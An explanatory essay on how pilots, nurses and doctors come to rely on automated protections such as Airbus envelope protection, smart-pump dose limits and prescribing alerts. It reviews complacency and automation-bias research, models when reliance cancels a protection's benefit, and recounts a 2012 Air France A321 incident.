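# Operator reliance on automated protections, and what happens when the protections lapse

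## Automated limits in cockpits, hospitals and military command

An automated protection blocks, limits or warns against a dangerous action by the person operating a machine. Many airliners have software that keeps the wing from stalling however hard the pilot pulls on the stick. In hospitals, infusion pumps block some overdoses, and prescribing software warns a doctor who orders a drug to which the patient is allergic. Several authors have proposed military software that would warn against unlawful orders. These protections prevent accidents, but they also raise the question of what people who work with them every day stop checking themselves, and what happens when a protection does not act. The answer depends partly on the psychology of reliance and partly on what each protection does, when it works, and what the operator sees when it does not.

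### Stalls and envelope protection

A wing produces lift as long as air flows smoothly over it. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift and more drag, up to a critical point. Beyond that point, the air separates from the upper surface and lift falls. This is called a stall, and it does not mean that the engines have stopped. The aircraft can drop abruptly and go out of control unless the pilot reduces the angle, usually by lowering the nose.

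Low speed causes a stall only indirectly. The FAA stresses in *Angle of Attack Awareness*, a fact sheet for private pilots, that a wing can stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting. The "stalling speed" applies to one weight and configuration in steady flight, and it rises in a steep turn. Pilots cannot see the angle of attack without a dedicated indicator.

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each control surface. Envelope protection is the part of the computers' software that keeps the aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads. Airbus brought it into wide use with the A320 in 1988. *Flight envelope protection* (Airbus, 2023) lists limits on angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and structural loads, along with extra thrust when the aircraft is short of energy.

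The full set of protections operates in normal law, the everyday control mode. Pulling the stick back ordinarily commands a load factor, which determines how tight the pull-up is. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold that Airbus calls Alpha Prot, the stick's position sets the angle of attack itself. Holding the stick fully back produces Alpha Max, the highest angle the pilot can command, which is below the stall. If the engines cannot hold the aircraft level at that angle, it will sink, but the wing will not stall.

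Airbus sets these angles by flight test, first finding where the aircraft stalls and then tuning the thresholds. Airbus's *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) calls the result a "safety net" and tells crews who must suddenly avoid the ground or another aircraft to rely on it and pull fully back "without any limitation". Relying on the protection is therefore part of the emergency procedure, and a pilot who hesitated to do so would get less performance from the aircraft.

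In July 2012, the captain of an Air France A321 approaching Paris pulled the thrust levers to idle, which disconnected the automatic thrust. Both pilots then looked outside for another aircraft while the autopilot held altitude, which slowed the aircraft. At 177 knots, 26 below the lowest speed the crew could select, the high angle of attack protection engaged and the autopilot disconnected. The captain added thrust and pulled back on the sidestick for about ten seconds. The aircraft sank 160 feet below its assigned altitude, then climbed away. The French investigators' report, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (BEA, 2014), found that the captain had not recognised that the protection was active. The autopilot's disconnection set off an alarm, but the protection has no sound of its own and is indicated only by a striped amber and black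 band on the speed scale.

According to Airbus, normal law stays active after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of the protections. Faulty airspeed readings can also have this effect. The A330 takes three measurements of airspeed, and its flight-control computers discard one that differs too much from the other two. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject those as well and revert to a form of alternate law.

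In alternate law, the aircraft no longer limits its angle of attack. A voice still warns "STALL, STALL", but a pilot who keeps pulling back can stall the aircraft. Full back stick, the recommended emergency input in normal law, can therefore cause a loss of control. The stick otherwise controls pitch much as before, so ordinary handling gives little hint that the limit has gone. A further mode, direct law, has none of the protections. Airbus tells crews to begin stall recovery immediately if a stall warning sounds, because the aircraft may have reverted to an unprotected law.

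Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. The manufacturer's figure is good evidence that these newer aircraft are safer in this respect, but weaker evidence of how much the protections contributed, because the generations it compares differ in many ways besides their control laws.

### Dose limits and order alerts

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid to a patient at a programmed rate. A "smart" pump adds dose-error reduction software, a library of drugs with limits on dose, concentration and rate. The hospital sets these limits and can vary them between units, such as a surgical ward and a neonatal unit. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, cite a survey in which the share of US hospitals with smart pumps rose from 44% in 2007 to 72.9% in 2013. Nearly all have them now,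 according to the *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety body.

Suppose the pump's drug library gives a drug a soft limit of 10 units an hour and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who enters 12 sees a warning but can confirm the dose and start the infusion. A nurse who enters 50 instead of 5.0 cannot start the infusion at that setting. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, explains in *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021) that the nurse can then either enter a dose within the limits or program a "basic infusion" outside the library, where the software has no drug limit to apply. The commission gives the example of a busy nurse who enters the wrong flow rate this way and seriously injures a patient.

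Order-entry software checks drug orders as doctors enter them. Its clinical decision support compares each order with the allergies, other drugs, laboratory results and sometimes diagnoses in the patient's record, and shows an alert if it detects a conflict. Many alerts are soft stops, which the doctor only has to acknowledge. Others block the order, and according to the review *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, some of these let the doctor continue only after a significant further step, such as calling a pharmacist.

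Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) cites an early study at a Boston hospital in which order entry cut medication errors from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. But AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, points to usability tests in which systems with decision support still accepted unsafe orders and clinicians easily bypassed safety steps.

### The proposed military counterpart

A legality check is software that assesses whether a military order or proposed strike complies with the law of armed conflict. Depending on its design, it would advise the commander, warn and refer the matter to someone senior, or refuse. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a version for autonomous systems that allows an engagement, escalates it to a named commander, or denies it if it falls outside the approved mission plan. The commander and legal officer would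 still distinguish civilians from military targets and judge whether the harm is proportionate.

O'Keefe and colleagues go further and propose "law-following AI" agents that would refuse illegal actions even when those actions served the people they work for, a proposal summarised in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). Grimal and Pollard also consider refusal in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, where they ask whether a future machine should refuse an order that appears manifestly unlawful.

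### Limits, coverage and lapses

A hard limit is a protection that the operator cannot override in the mode in use, such as Alpha Max in an Airbus's normal law. A soft limit warns or resists but lets the operator proceed, like an allergy alert that a doctor can dismiss. An operator can lose a hard limit when the mode changes, whether deliberately, as when a nurse leaves the drug library, or unintentionally, as when a pilot loses normal law. When an Airbus reverts to alternate law, a soft limit (the stall warning) replaces a hard one.

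Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that a working protection stops. Hospitals have measured something close to it for years, using a test from the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals. The group supplies invented patients and dangerous orders, most of them modelled on real cases of injury or death. Staff enter these into the hospital's system and record which raise the right alert. To meet the standard, a hospital's system must raise alerts for at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors.

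Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of these tests at 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The average hides a great deal:

| Type of danger in the test order | Mean score, 2009 | Mean score, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
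| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| All types together | 53.9% | 65.6% |

A doctor who judged the system by its record on allergies would greatly overestimate its performance on diagnoses. Hospitals volunteer for the test, so Classen and colleagues suspect the true national figures were lower. The test also counts an alert as a success whether or not a real doctor would heed it, so it overstates how many errors the software prevents.

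These scores are now several years old. Becker's Hospital Review later reported in *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* that about 88% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard, but that figure doesn't show how many errors each hospital catches. One vendor's drug-checking product scored 94% with every function enabled, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, but hospitals have wide latitude in how they set up and maintain such software, which also affects coverage.

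If a nurse picks the wrong drug from an infusion pump's library, the pump compares the dose with that drug's limits and may give no warning. The Joint Commission cites a 2013 analysis by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, which concluded that dose-error reduction software could have prevented 28% of infusion errors. Connecting the pumps to patients' electronic records could have averted 75% of the reported problems.

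Availability is the share of time that the protection is working. For pumps, the nearest common measure is the share of infusions run with the dose-error software on. The ISMP recommends a target of at least 95%, according to American Nurse. The ISMP also lists failure to engage the software, wrong library entries and overridden alerts as frequent sources of pump errors. Even a pump in perfect order lacks this protection when someone programs it outside the library.

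Low coverage and low availability both let dangerous actions through, and a high level of one does not make up for a low level of the other. If a protection has 90% coverage and 95% availability, and 1,000 dangerous actions are spread evenly over time, it is working for 950 of them and stops 855. Of the 145 that get through, 95 happen while it is working but fall outside its coverage, and 50 happen while it is down.

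A lapse is a period in which the protection is absent or degraded. In an announced lapse, the system notifies the operator. When an Airbus enters alternate law, for example, a cockpit message reports the change and the loss of protections. In a silent lapse, the operator gets no notice. A hospital may revise a drug's limits in its pump library, for example, while one pump misses the update and keeps applying the old limits. If nothing on the pump's screen shows this, the lapse is silent. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to set such pumps aside until they have the new library, and to buy models that make it obvious when they are running outside the dose-error software.

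### Three meanings of silence

Automated protections usually do nothing that the operator can notice. When a doctor signs an order and no alert appears, the order may be safe, the checking software may be down, or the order may be dangerous in a way the software does not check. The doctor's screen looks the same in all three cases. Similarly, a legality check would raise no alert about a military strike that fitted the approved plan but relied on outdated intelligence.

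Suppose that one order in 100 is dangerous, and that the software catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. While the software is working, about one in 990 orders that pass without an alert is dangerous, so a doctor is right to take some reassurance from the lack of an alert. When the software is down, no order triggers an alert, and the risk that an order without one is dangerous rises about tenfold, to one in 100.

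A doctor is unlikely to notice during routine work that the alerts have stopped. Even a working system would pass 99 of every 100 orders without an alert, so the doctor could sign dozens before reaching one it would have stopped, and that order would also go through without an alert.

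## Reliance, complacency, automation bias and risk compensation

A doctor who signs dozens of orders without noticing that the alerts have stopped may be careless, or may be trusting the software as much as its record warrants. The patient can suffer the same harm in either case. Researchers have several terms for the doctor's behavior and often use them loosely, so it helps to define them before looking at the evidence.

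### One nurse, four notions

Suppose a doctor has ordered a drug at 5 units an hour, and a nurse is programming the infusion pump. The soft limit is again 10 and the hard limit 20, so if the nurse types 8 by mistake, the pump gives no warning.

Reliance means acting on the assumption that a protection will work, with or without good reason. The nurse relies on the pump when pressing start, believing that it would have stopped a serious slip. Reliance can be appropriate, as when an Airbus crew pulls the sidestick fully back to avoid a mountain and relies on envelope protection, as the manufacturer instructs.

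Complacency means checking less than the stakes and the known reliability of the protection warrant. A nurse who knows that the pump cannot catch a small overdose, and that a small overdose of this drug can kill, is complacent to start the infusion without rereading the screen. Skipping the same check on a harmless fluid may be sensible. Complacency also depends on what the nurse could know, so a nurse whose pump has missed a library update without any warning is not complacent for trusting the usual limits.

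Automation bias means using an automated cue, or its absence, in place of one's own search for information. Here the nurse can't remember whether the order was for 5 or 8, and the order is on a computer across the room. The nurse enters 8, sees no warning, and takes that as confirmation. The result is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. A commission error means following automated advice that is wrong, such as when a nurse lowers a correct but unusually high dose because the pump warned about it.

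Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection makes the activity safer. The nurse might program pumps while answering a relative's questions, or agree to take an extra patient, expecting the pump to catch any slip. This changes how the nurse does the job before any checking takes place, and the nurse may have chosen it deliberately.

An investigator could not tell from the 8 on the pump's screen alone which of these had happened. They would also need to know what the nurse looked at before pressing start and how the same nurse works with a pump that has no limits. Researchers can record both far more easily in a laboratory than in a hospital.

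### Attention as a common cause

Psychologists studied complacency and automation bias separately for years, complacency mostly in people monitoring automatic systems and automation bias in people taking advice from them. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that both come largely from how people distribute their attention.

In their account, each person starts with some tendency to trust automation, which depends on temperament, experience and the machine's record. When other work needs attention, the person shifts attention away from whatever the automation covers. A nurse with four patients may then stop looking at the original order, or may look at it without taking it in. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the automation is usually right, and each uneventful shift strengthens the habit. A failure weakens the habit only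 if the person notices it, which is one reason to expect silent lapses to be more dangerous than announced ones.

If this is right, complacency should appear mainly when people have several things to do at once, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that pattern in the experiments they reviewed. The effects appeared in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove them.

Incident reports fit the account fairly well. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported to NASA's confidential reporting system. The major problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category. However, pilots who file reports may find it easier to admit to distraction than to trusting a machine too much.

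Personality seems to play some part. Gawron also describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, who gave 40 students a questionnaire meant to measure potential for complacency. Students with high scores were worse at monitoring an automated system for failures. But the scores also correlated with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71) and with proneness to boredom (0.60), so the questionnaire may measure distractibility as much as trust.

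*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve attitudes. It presents a computer model, built from simple interconnected units, that reproduces several of the main findings, including the basic decline in monitoring and its dependence on how complex the task is. The model can't establish what happens in a pilot's mind, but it weakens the claim that an operator who misses a failure must have been smug.

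### Steady automation and missed failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. The 40 participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel in the aircraft's tanks, and were responsible for gauges that the computer normally monitored.

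*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report from the same laboratory, describes the design in detail for 24 participants. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions appeared on the gauges. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice it and press a key. The researchers told participants beforehand that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

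For some participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. The participants with variable automation soon caught more than 80% of the automation's failures. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives average detection rates of 82% for this group and 33% for the group with constant automation. Both groups had done the task about equally well by hand.

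When the automation was steady, people whose automation missed 7 malfunctions in every block were not significantly better at catching them than people whose automation missed 2. The researchers' explanation was that people form a fixed impression of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way. But the groups were small, and in a later experiment by May and colleagues, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who monitored by hand.

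For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The people who had worked with steady automation improved but never reached the other group's level. They had supervised the automation for less than two hours in total.

In the second of the two 1993 experiments, participants only had to monitor the automation. Detection was very good, and the automation's consistency no longer mattered. This strongly supports the attentional account, since the same automation did little harm when people had nothing else to do. Pilots on approach and nurses on a busy ward seldom have only monitoring to do.

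Real protections also fail much less often than one time in eight. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. They also tested whether people could catch a single failure across three sessions, and monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system. Monitoring was worst on the displays that took the most thought to read.

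Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), appears to cover the same two studies. It adds that participants who reported more trust in automation monitored less well overall. The causation behind this correlation could run in either direction, because people who rarely look at a display will rarely see it go wrong and so have little reason to trust it less.

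### When the aid says nothing

In the gauge experiments, people supervised automation that did a job. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested something closer to the doctor waiting for an alert. Aviation Today (2000) reported that 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. All of them could see the instruments, which were always right, and half also had a computer aid that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do.

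The aid was very reliable, but it gave no prompt for a few events. Participants without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, compared with 59% for participants who had it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

The omission result is more important for protections. As a group, people with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, nearly 14 times the rate of people who had never had any help. These events were no harder to see than any others, and the instruments had not changed. The people with the aid had apparently stopped looking at the instruments unless prompted.

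The comparison covers only the events on which the aid failed, so it doesn't show that an aid of this kind is always harmful. Suppose that people always respond correctly when the aid flags an event, and miss 41% of events when it doesn't. They would then do better with the aid than with instruments alone only if it flagged more than about 93% of events. This threshold is specific to this task and these students, and professionals with lives at stake may check their instruments more often. Researchers have since looked for the same errors in clinicians and soldiers.

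People do not always use automation when it is available. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could hand a simple categorisation task to a computer. Only 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% under a heavy workload. But the share who used it did not fall after the automation failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout the failure.

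### Warnings compared with automatic action

It would be useful to know whether hard limits or soft limits leave people worse off when they fail.

Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that automating more of a task tended to improve performance while the automation worked, but worsen it when people had to take the task back after a complete breakdown. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine use and −0.34 after a breakdown, on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that performance improves with every step up in automation. Only nine of the experiments tested people after a breakdown, and five of those found the harmful effect.

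The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90. Only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a breakdown, so the second average is not conclusive. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, where they think behaviour emerges in ways that simple tasks do not reproduce.

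Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, had 192 people work as air traffic controllers in a simulation. One aid highlighted pairs of aircraft on course to come too close and left the person to separate them. A second aid separated the aircraft automatically. Some participants had one aid and some had both, and the automation failed once.

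| Aids provided | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic separation only | Separation | – |
| Both | Separation only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

The highlighting did less than the automatic separation, but caused far more misses when it failed. Bowden and colleagues think that participants had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they did not examine aircraft that it left unmarked. When only the automatic separation failed, the highlighting helped participants notice the failure about 24 seconds sooner.

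These results need not contradict the meta-analysis. After a complete breakdown, a person has to perform the whole task again, so practice at choosing actions helps. The controllers, however, had to notice that one warning had not appeared. A modest aid may keep a person's skills fresher than a more extensive one and still be more dangerous if it fails without warning. On this evidence, leaving the final decision to a human does not by itself make a soft limit safer than a hard one.

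*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings for cars that steer and brake by themselves under the driver's supervision. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Whether people stop paying attention depends on details of the system and the task.

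### Noticing that a protection has got worse

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how bad a protection must become before people realise that something has changed, which none of the experiments above did. Sixty people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In training they learned the aid's reliability, which was either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had got worse.

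By the end of the 100 trials, it took a loss of about 4.6 points for half the participants to report a failure if the aid had started at 90%, compared with 2.5 points if it had started at 75%. When a machine has a good record, people seem to put its first few extra mistakes down to chance.

People working with the poorer aid reported failures sooner partly because they were more likely to report them without cause. The fitted curves in the study imply that, when nothing had changed, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure in the 75% aid, against about 9% for the 90% aid. The delay in reporting real failures is more telling. When a 90% aid dropped to 80%, doubling its mistakes, the same curves imply that a typical participant had only about a 14% chance of having reported the drop after 20 trials, and a little over 50% after 40.

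These participants were unusually well placed to notice the aid deteriorating because they knew it might, had a button for reporting it, and verified every output. A doctor signing orders has none of these advantages, and when an alert fails to appear, there is no visible mistake to count.

Feedback may not solve the problem either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, participants used an automated aid whose reliability changed between blocks of trials, and they received immediate feedback on how well they had done. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust in it did not.

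People may also rely most on an aid when they are least able to check it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports experiments in which people categorised shapes with and without automated help. They sought the help more often, and were more influenced by it, when the task was difficult. A nurse who knows a drug well can spot a wrong dose without the pump, so the absence of an alarm probably has most influence on a nurse who has never used the drug before.

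### Anti-lock brakes in Munich

Risk compensation concerns what people attempt, rather than what they check, which was the subject of the experiments so far. The best-known evidence for it comes from the roads. Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which lets the driver keep steering. A Munich taxi company fitted them to some of its cabs and left ordinary brakes on the others, which were otherwise identical. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) followed the fleet for three years, during which the cabs had 747 accidents. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

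The accident counts could simply mean that anti-lock brakes don't prevent many accidents in city traffic, so the researchers also looked at how the drivers behaved. Instruments in 20 of the cabs recorded extremely hard braking more often in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers, without knowing which brakes a cab had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. Drivers seem to have responded to the extra safety by driving harder.

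Electronic stability control gives a different result. It brakes individual wheels automatically when a car begins to skid, so it resembles envelope protection more closely than anti-lock brakes do. Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared car models before and after they gained the system. In a 2006 paper he estimated that it cut the risk of fatal single-vehicle crashes by 56%. Some drivers may have become bolder, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

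The difference may arise because drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn to exploit them, whereas stability control rarely intervenes and most drivers never discover what it allows. If so, a protection that operators encounter often, such as a pump's dose limits, should lead to more risk compensation than one they almost never trigger. This is a guess based on two technologies, and it leaves out professional norms, which may restrain a nurse or an airline pilot more than they restrain a taxi driver paid by the fare.

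### Could the operator be right not to check?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki identified a major problem for research on complacency, which is that a missed failure does not prove the operator was complacent. A person monitoring several systems cannot watch them all constantly, so the sensible policy is to check each as often as its failure rate and importance deserve. A very reliable system then gets only an occasional check, and even someone who follows this policy perfectly will miss some failures that happen while they are checking something else. To prove complacency, a researcher must show that the person checked less often than the best available policy required.

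The nurse's case shows how much a protection can change the best policy. Suppose one infusion in 200 has a dangerous programming error, and that rereading the screen always reveals it. Without protection, the nurse prevents one dangerous infusion for every 200 rereadings. With a working protection that stops 95% of the errors, preventing one takes 4,000 rereadings. At ten seconds each, that is about 11 hours of work, which might do more good elsewhere on the ward. A nurse who rereads less because the pump is good may therefore be judging its reliability correctly.

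One reply is that researchers can measure checking directly and compare it with a standard. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. The researchers knew which information a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and they recorded what each participant looked up. Participants looked up too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check least.

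The other reply comes from the 1992 gauge experiment. For some participants, the automation missed 7 malfunctions in every block, while for others it alternated between missing 2 and missing 7. The first group had more failures to catch, so they should have checked the gauges more often if they were dividing their attention optimally. Because they caught fewer failures than the second group, optimal sampling can't explain the whole effect.

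Even so, Moray and Inagaki are right, and that makes the practical problem worse. Suppose a nurse follows the best policy for a pump that stops 95% of errors, and the protection then lapses without notice. Each rereading is now worth 20 times as much as the nurse believes. The nurse has made no mistake that training could correct, because the policy was right for the pump as the nurse knew it. A safety programme that looks only for lazy operators will miss rational ones, who can also be badly exposed to a silent lapse.

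### Complacency as a verdict

In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" is one of several folk explanations in human factors research that replace one label with another. An investigator finds that a pilot missed something, infers that the pilot was complacent, and then offers complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. No evidence could refute such an explanation, because the only evidence for it is the accident itself.

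Some official usage is open to this criticism. According to Gawron, NASA's reporting system defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". After an accident, everyone knows that the state was not satisfactory, so the assumption looks unjustified. An analyst also has to read the self-satisfaction into the report.

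Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance", as used in health care, suggests a mistaken idea of the cause and so leads organisations to the wrong remedy, most often training or a new procedure. Several different mechanisms can make a person miss what an alerting system has missed, and training does not address them all. For example, the cause may be a screen design that buries the original order three menus down.

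Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They pointed to experiments in which researchers define complacency by what people do and make testable predictions about when it will occur. For example, researchers predicted that complacency would disappear when people had only one task, and it did.

The reply holds for the laboratory studies but not for the accident reports. In an experiment, the researcher sets the automation's reliability in advance and includes a group that works without it. An accident investigator has one crew, one outcome and no control group. It is reasonable to conclude from the experiments that people in general check less when a protection is steady and they are busy, and still not to call a particular pilot "complacent" unless the record shows what that pilot knew and failed to look at.

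### When does reliance cancel the benefit?

People may rely on a protection and still be much safer with it. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how far their own care can decline before the protection does more harm than good.

Let e0 be the rate at which people make dangerous errors when they have no protection, and e1 the rate when they have one and have come to lean on it. The protection has coverage c and availability a, so over a long period it stops a share ac of the errors. The share that gets through is 1 − ac. Harm is proportional to e0 without the protection, and to e1(1 − ac) with it. Harm therefore falls overall as long as

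e1/e0 < 1/(1 − ac).

Suppose nurses make 10 dangerous errors in every 1,000 infusions without dose limits. The hospital introduces limits with a coverage of 0.6 and an availability of 0.9, which together stop 54% of errors. If the nurses grow less careful and make 15 errors per 1,000, about 7 reach patients, and the hospital is still safer than before. If they make 25, about 11.5 reach patients, and the hospital is less safe than it was without the limits.

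| Coverage | Availability | Share of errors stopped | Rise in errors that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 94% | 16.8-fold |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% | 6.9-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 59% | 2.5-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 54% | 2.2-fold |

With an excellent protection, errors could rise almost 17-fold before the benefit disappeared. Professionals seem unlikely to become that careless in general, so worries about complacency are a poor argument against installing one. A mediocre protection leaves much less room for extra errors. At the 65.6% that hospitals averaged in Leapfrog's 2018 tests, a threefold rise in errors would cancel the benefit even if the software never went down.

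Availability matters most when coverage is high. At a coverage of 0.95, a fall in availability from 0.99 to 0.90 removes more than half of the margin, whereas at 0.60 the same fall makes little difference. Availability is also harder to estimate than coverage, because unnoticed lapses go unlogged.

The formula assumes that errors are independent of lapses and that all errors do equal harm, and neither assumption is safe. A nurse in a hurry is more likely to program a basic infusion outside the drug library and also more likely to mistype the rate, so errors and lapses may well occur together. If errors are five times as common during lapses as at other times, the rise in errors that cancels the benefit of a protection with a coverage of 0.95 and an availability of 0.99 drops from nearly 17-fold to about 10-fold. The result is the same if errors are no more common during lapses but do five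 times as much harm. That could easily happen with a pump, because a lapse removes the hard limits that stop the largest overdoses.

The formula also holds only if the protection catches the new errors at the same rate as the old ones. If nurses become careless mainly about things the pump can't check, such as whether they have the right patient, real coverage is lower than in the tests.

A protection can reduce harm overall and still increase it during a lapse. Suppose again that nurses have the excellent protection, but now make 50 errors per 1,000 infusions instead of 10. Over a million infusions, the number of dangerous ones still falls from 10,000 to about 3,000. But the protection is down for 10,000 of those infusions, and all the errors made in that period get through. The result is 500 dangerous infusions, five times as many as nurses who had never had the protection would have caused.

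If the pump displayed a notice whenever its limits were off, and nurses immediately returned to their old level of care, lapses would do no extra harm and the formula would no longer depend on availability. The rise in errors that cancels the benefit would then be 1/(1 − c), or 20-fold for a coverage of 0.95. But participants in the 1992 gauge experiment only partly recovered after the automation shut down, so such a notice may not be enough to restore the old level of care.

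## Pilots who count on the aircraft to refuse

Airline pilots rely on envelope protection partly because their instructors teach them to. Airbus tells crews in its training manual that a pilot in danger can pull the sidestick fully back and the protection will maintain the best possible lift. BEA quotes the manual in the report on the A321 incident near Paris. Airbus calls pulling back "instinctive", and a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead will do it anyway. Without the protection, the pilot would have a few seconds to pull hard enough to clear the hill but not so hard that the wing stalled.

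Airbus also describes envelope protection as the third barrier against loss of control, meant for crews who have lost track of the situation or have to manoeuvre suddenly.

### When full back stick is the wrong response

The same manuals give nearly the opposite instruction to a pilot who has accidentally let the aircraft slow into the protection. That pilot should ease the stick forward, add thrust and leave the protection as soon as the situation allows. The pilot should also lower the nose in response to a stall warning, which may mean that normal law is no longer active. So a pilot in a slow aircraft has to know why it is slow and which law is active before deciding whether to pull or push.

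*Myths and Training* (Voss, 2011) reported that some pilots rely on envelope protection to fly them out of a stall, by setting full thrust, pulling back and leaving the rest to the aircraft. William Voss, then president of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, was writing after Air France 447, an A330 that lost its protections in 2009, stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. He connected this reliance with stall exercises flown at low altitude, where instructors had long taught pilots to lose as little height as possible. At cruising altitude, the manufacturer wants pilots to lower the nose and trade height for speed. Voss gave no figures, so his remark shows that this reliance existed but not how common it was.

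Thirty years after the A320 entered service, *High AOA Protection* (Airbus, 2018) introduced a video explaining the protection's principle and behaviour, citing recent experience in service.

### Paris, 2012

A computer fault had left the speed brakes unusable on an Air France A321, and the captain pulled back the thrust levers to descend faster. This did not help, because the engines were already at idle, but it turned off the automatic thrust without the copilot realising. After the aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet, its speed fell for about 30 seconds before either pilot noticed. The aircraft slowed to 26 knots below its lowest selectable speed.

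After the protection engaged, the captain saw that the speed was "in the red", but his priority was to hold 4,000 feet. He pulled the stick back to about three-quarters of its travel. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, also indicated nose-up, although BEA could not establish whether he followed it. The speed fell as low as 172 knots. As the thrust built up and the nose rose, he pushed the stick forward for about three seconds, which took the aircraft out of the protection, again without his noticing.

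The BEA blamed the unnecessary use of the thrust levers, poor coordination, two pilots looking outside at once, and inadequate training in recognising the protection. Training at the time demonstrated the protection in manual flight, but not what happens with the autopilot on, the automatic thrust off and the engines idling. A spoken low-energy warning existed, but it worked only below 2,000 feet with the flaps well extended, so it could not have sounded.

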